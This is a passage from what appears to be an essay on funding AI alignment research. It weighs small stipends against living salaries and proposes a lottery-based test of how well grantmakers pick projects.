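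If recipients already have enough to live on, for example from part-time work, this disadvantage disappears and the stipends support three times as many people. Small stipends therefore suit people who need computing time and some paid hours, while someone who has left a job to work on alignment needs a salary they can live on for a few years. AI agents strengthen the case for small stipends, since $20,000 would buy about 900 agent-hours at Anthropic's costs.

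On these assumptions, the first budget is more likely to find new agendas, and the second is more likely to keep people who already have one. A fund that chose the first could also test its grantmakers' judgement at little extra cost. From the projects that passed the harm screen, the grantmakers would pick 50, then draw another 50 by lot from the rest. Reviewers who didn't know how each project was chosen would then award the follow-on grants. With 50 projects in each group, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more in the share winning follow-on grants, so similar results wouldn't prove that the grantmakers lacked skill. But if their picks clearly did better, the fund could stop drawing lots.
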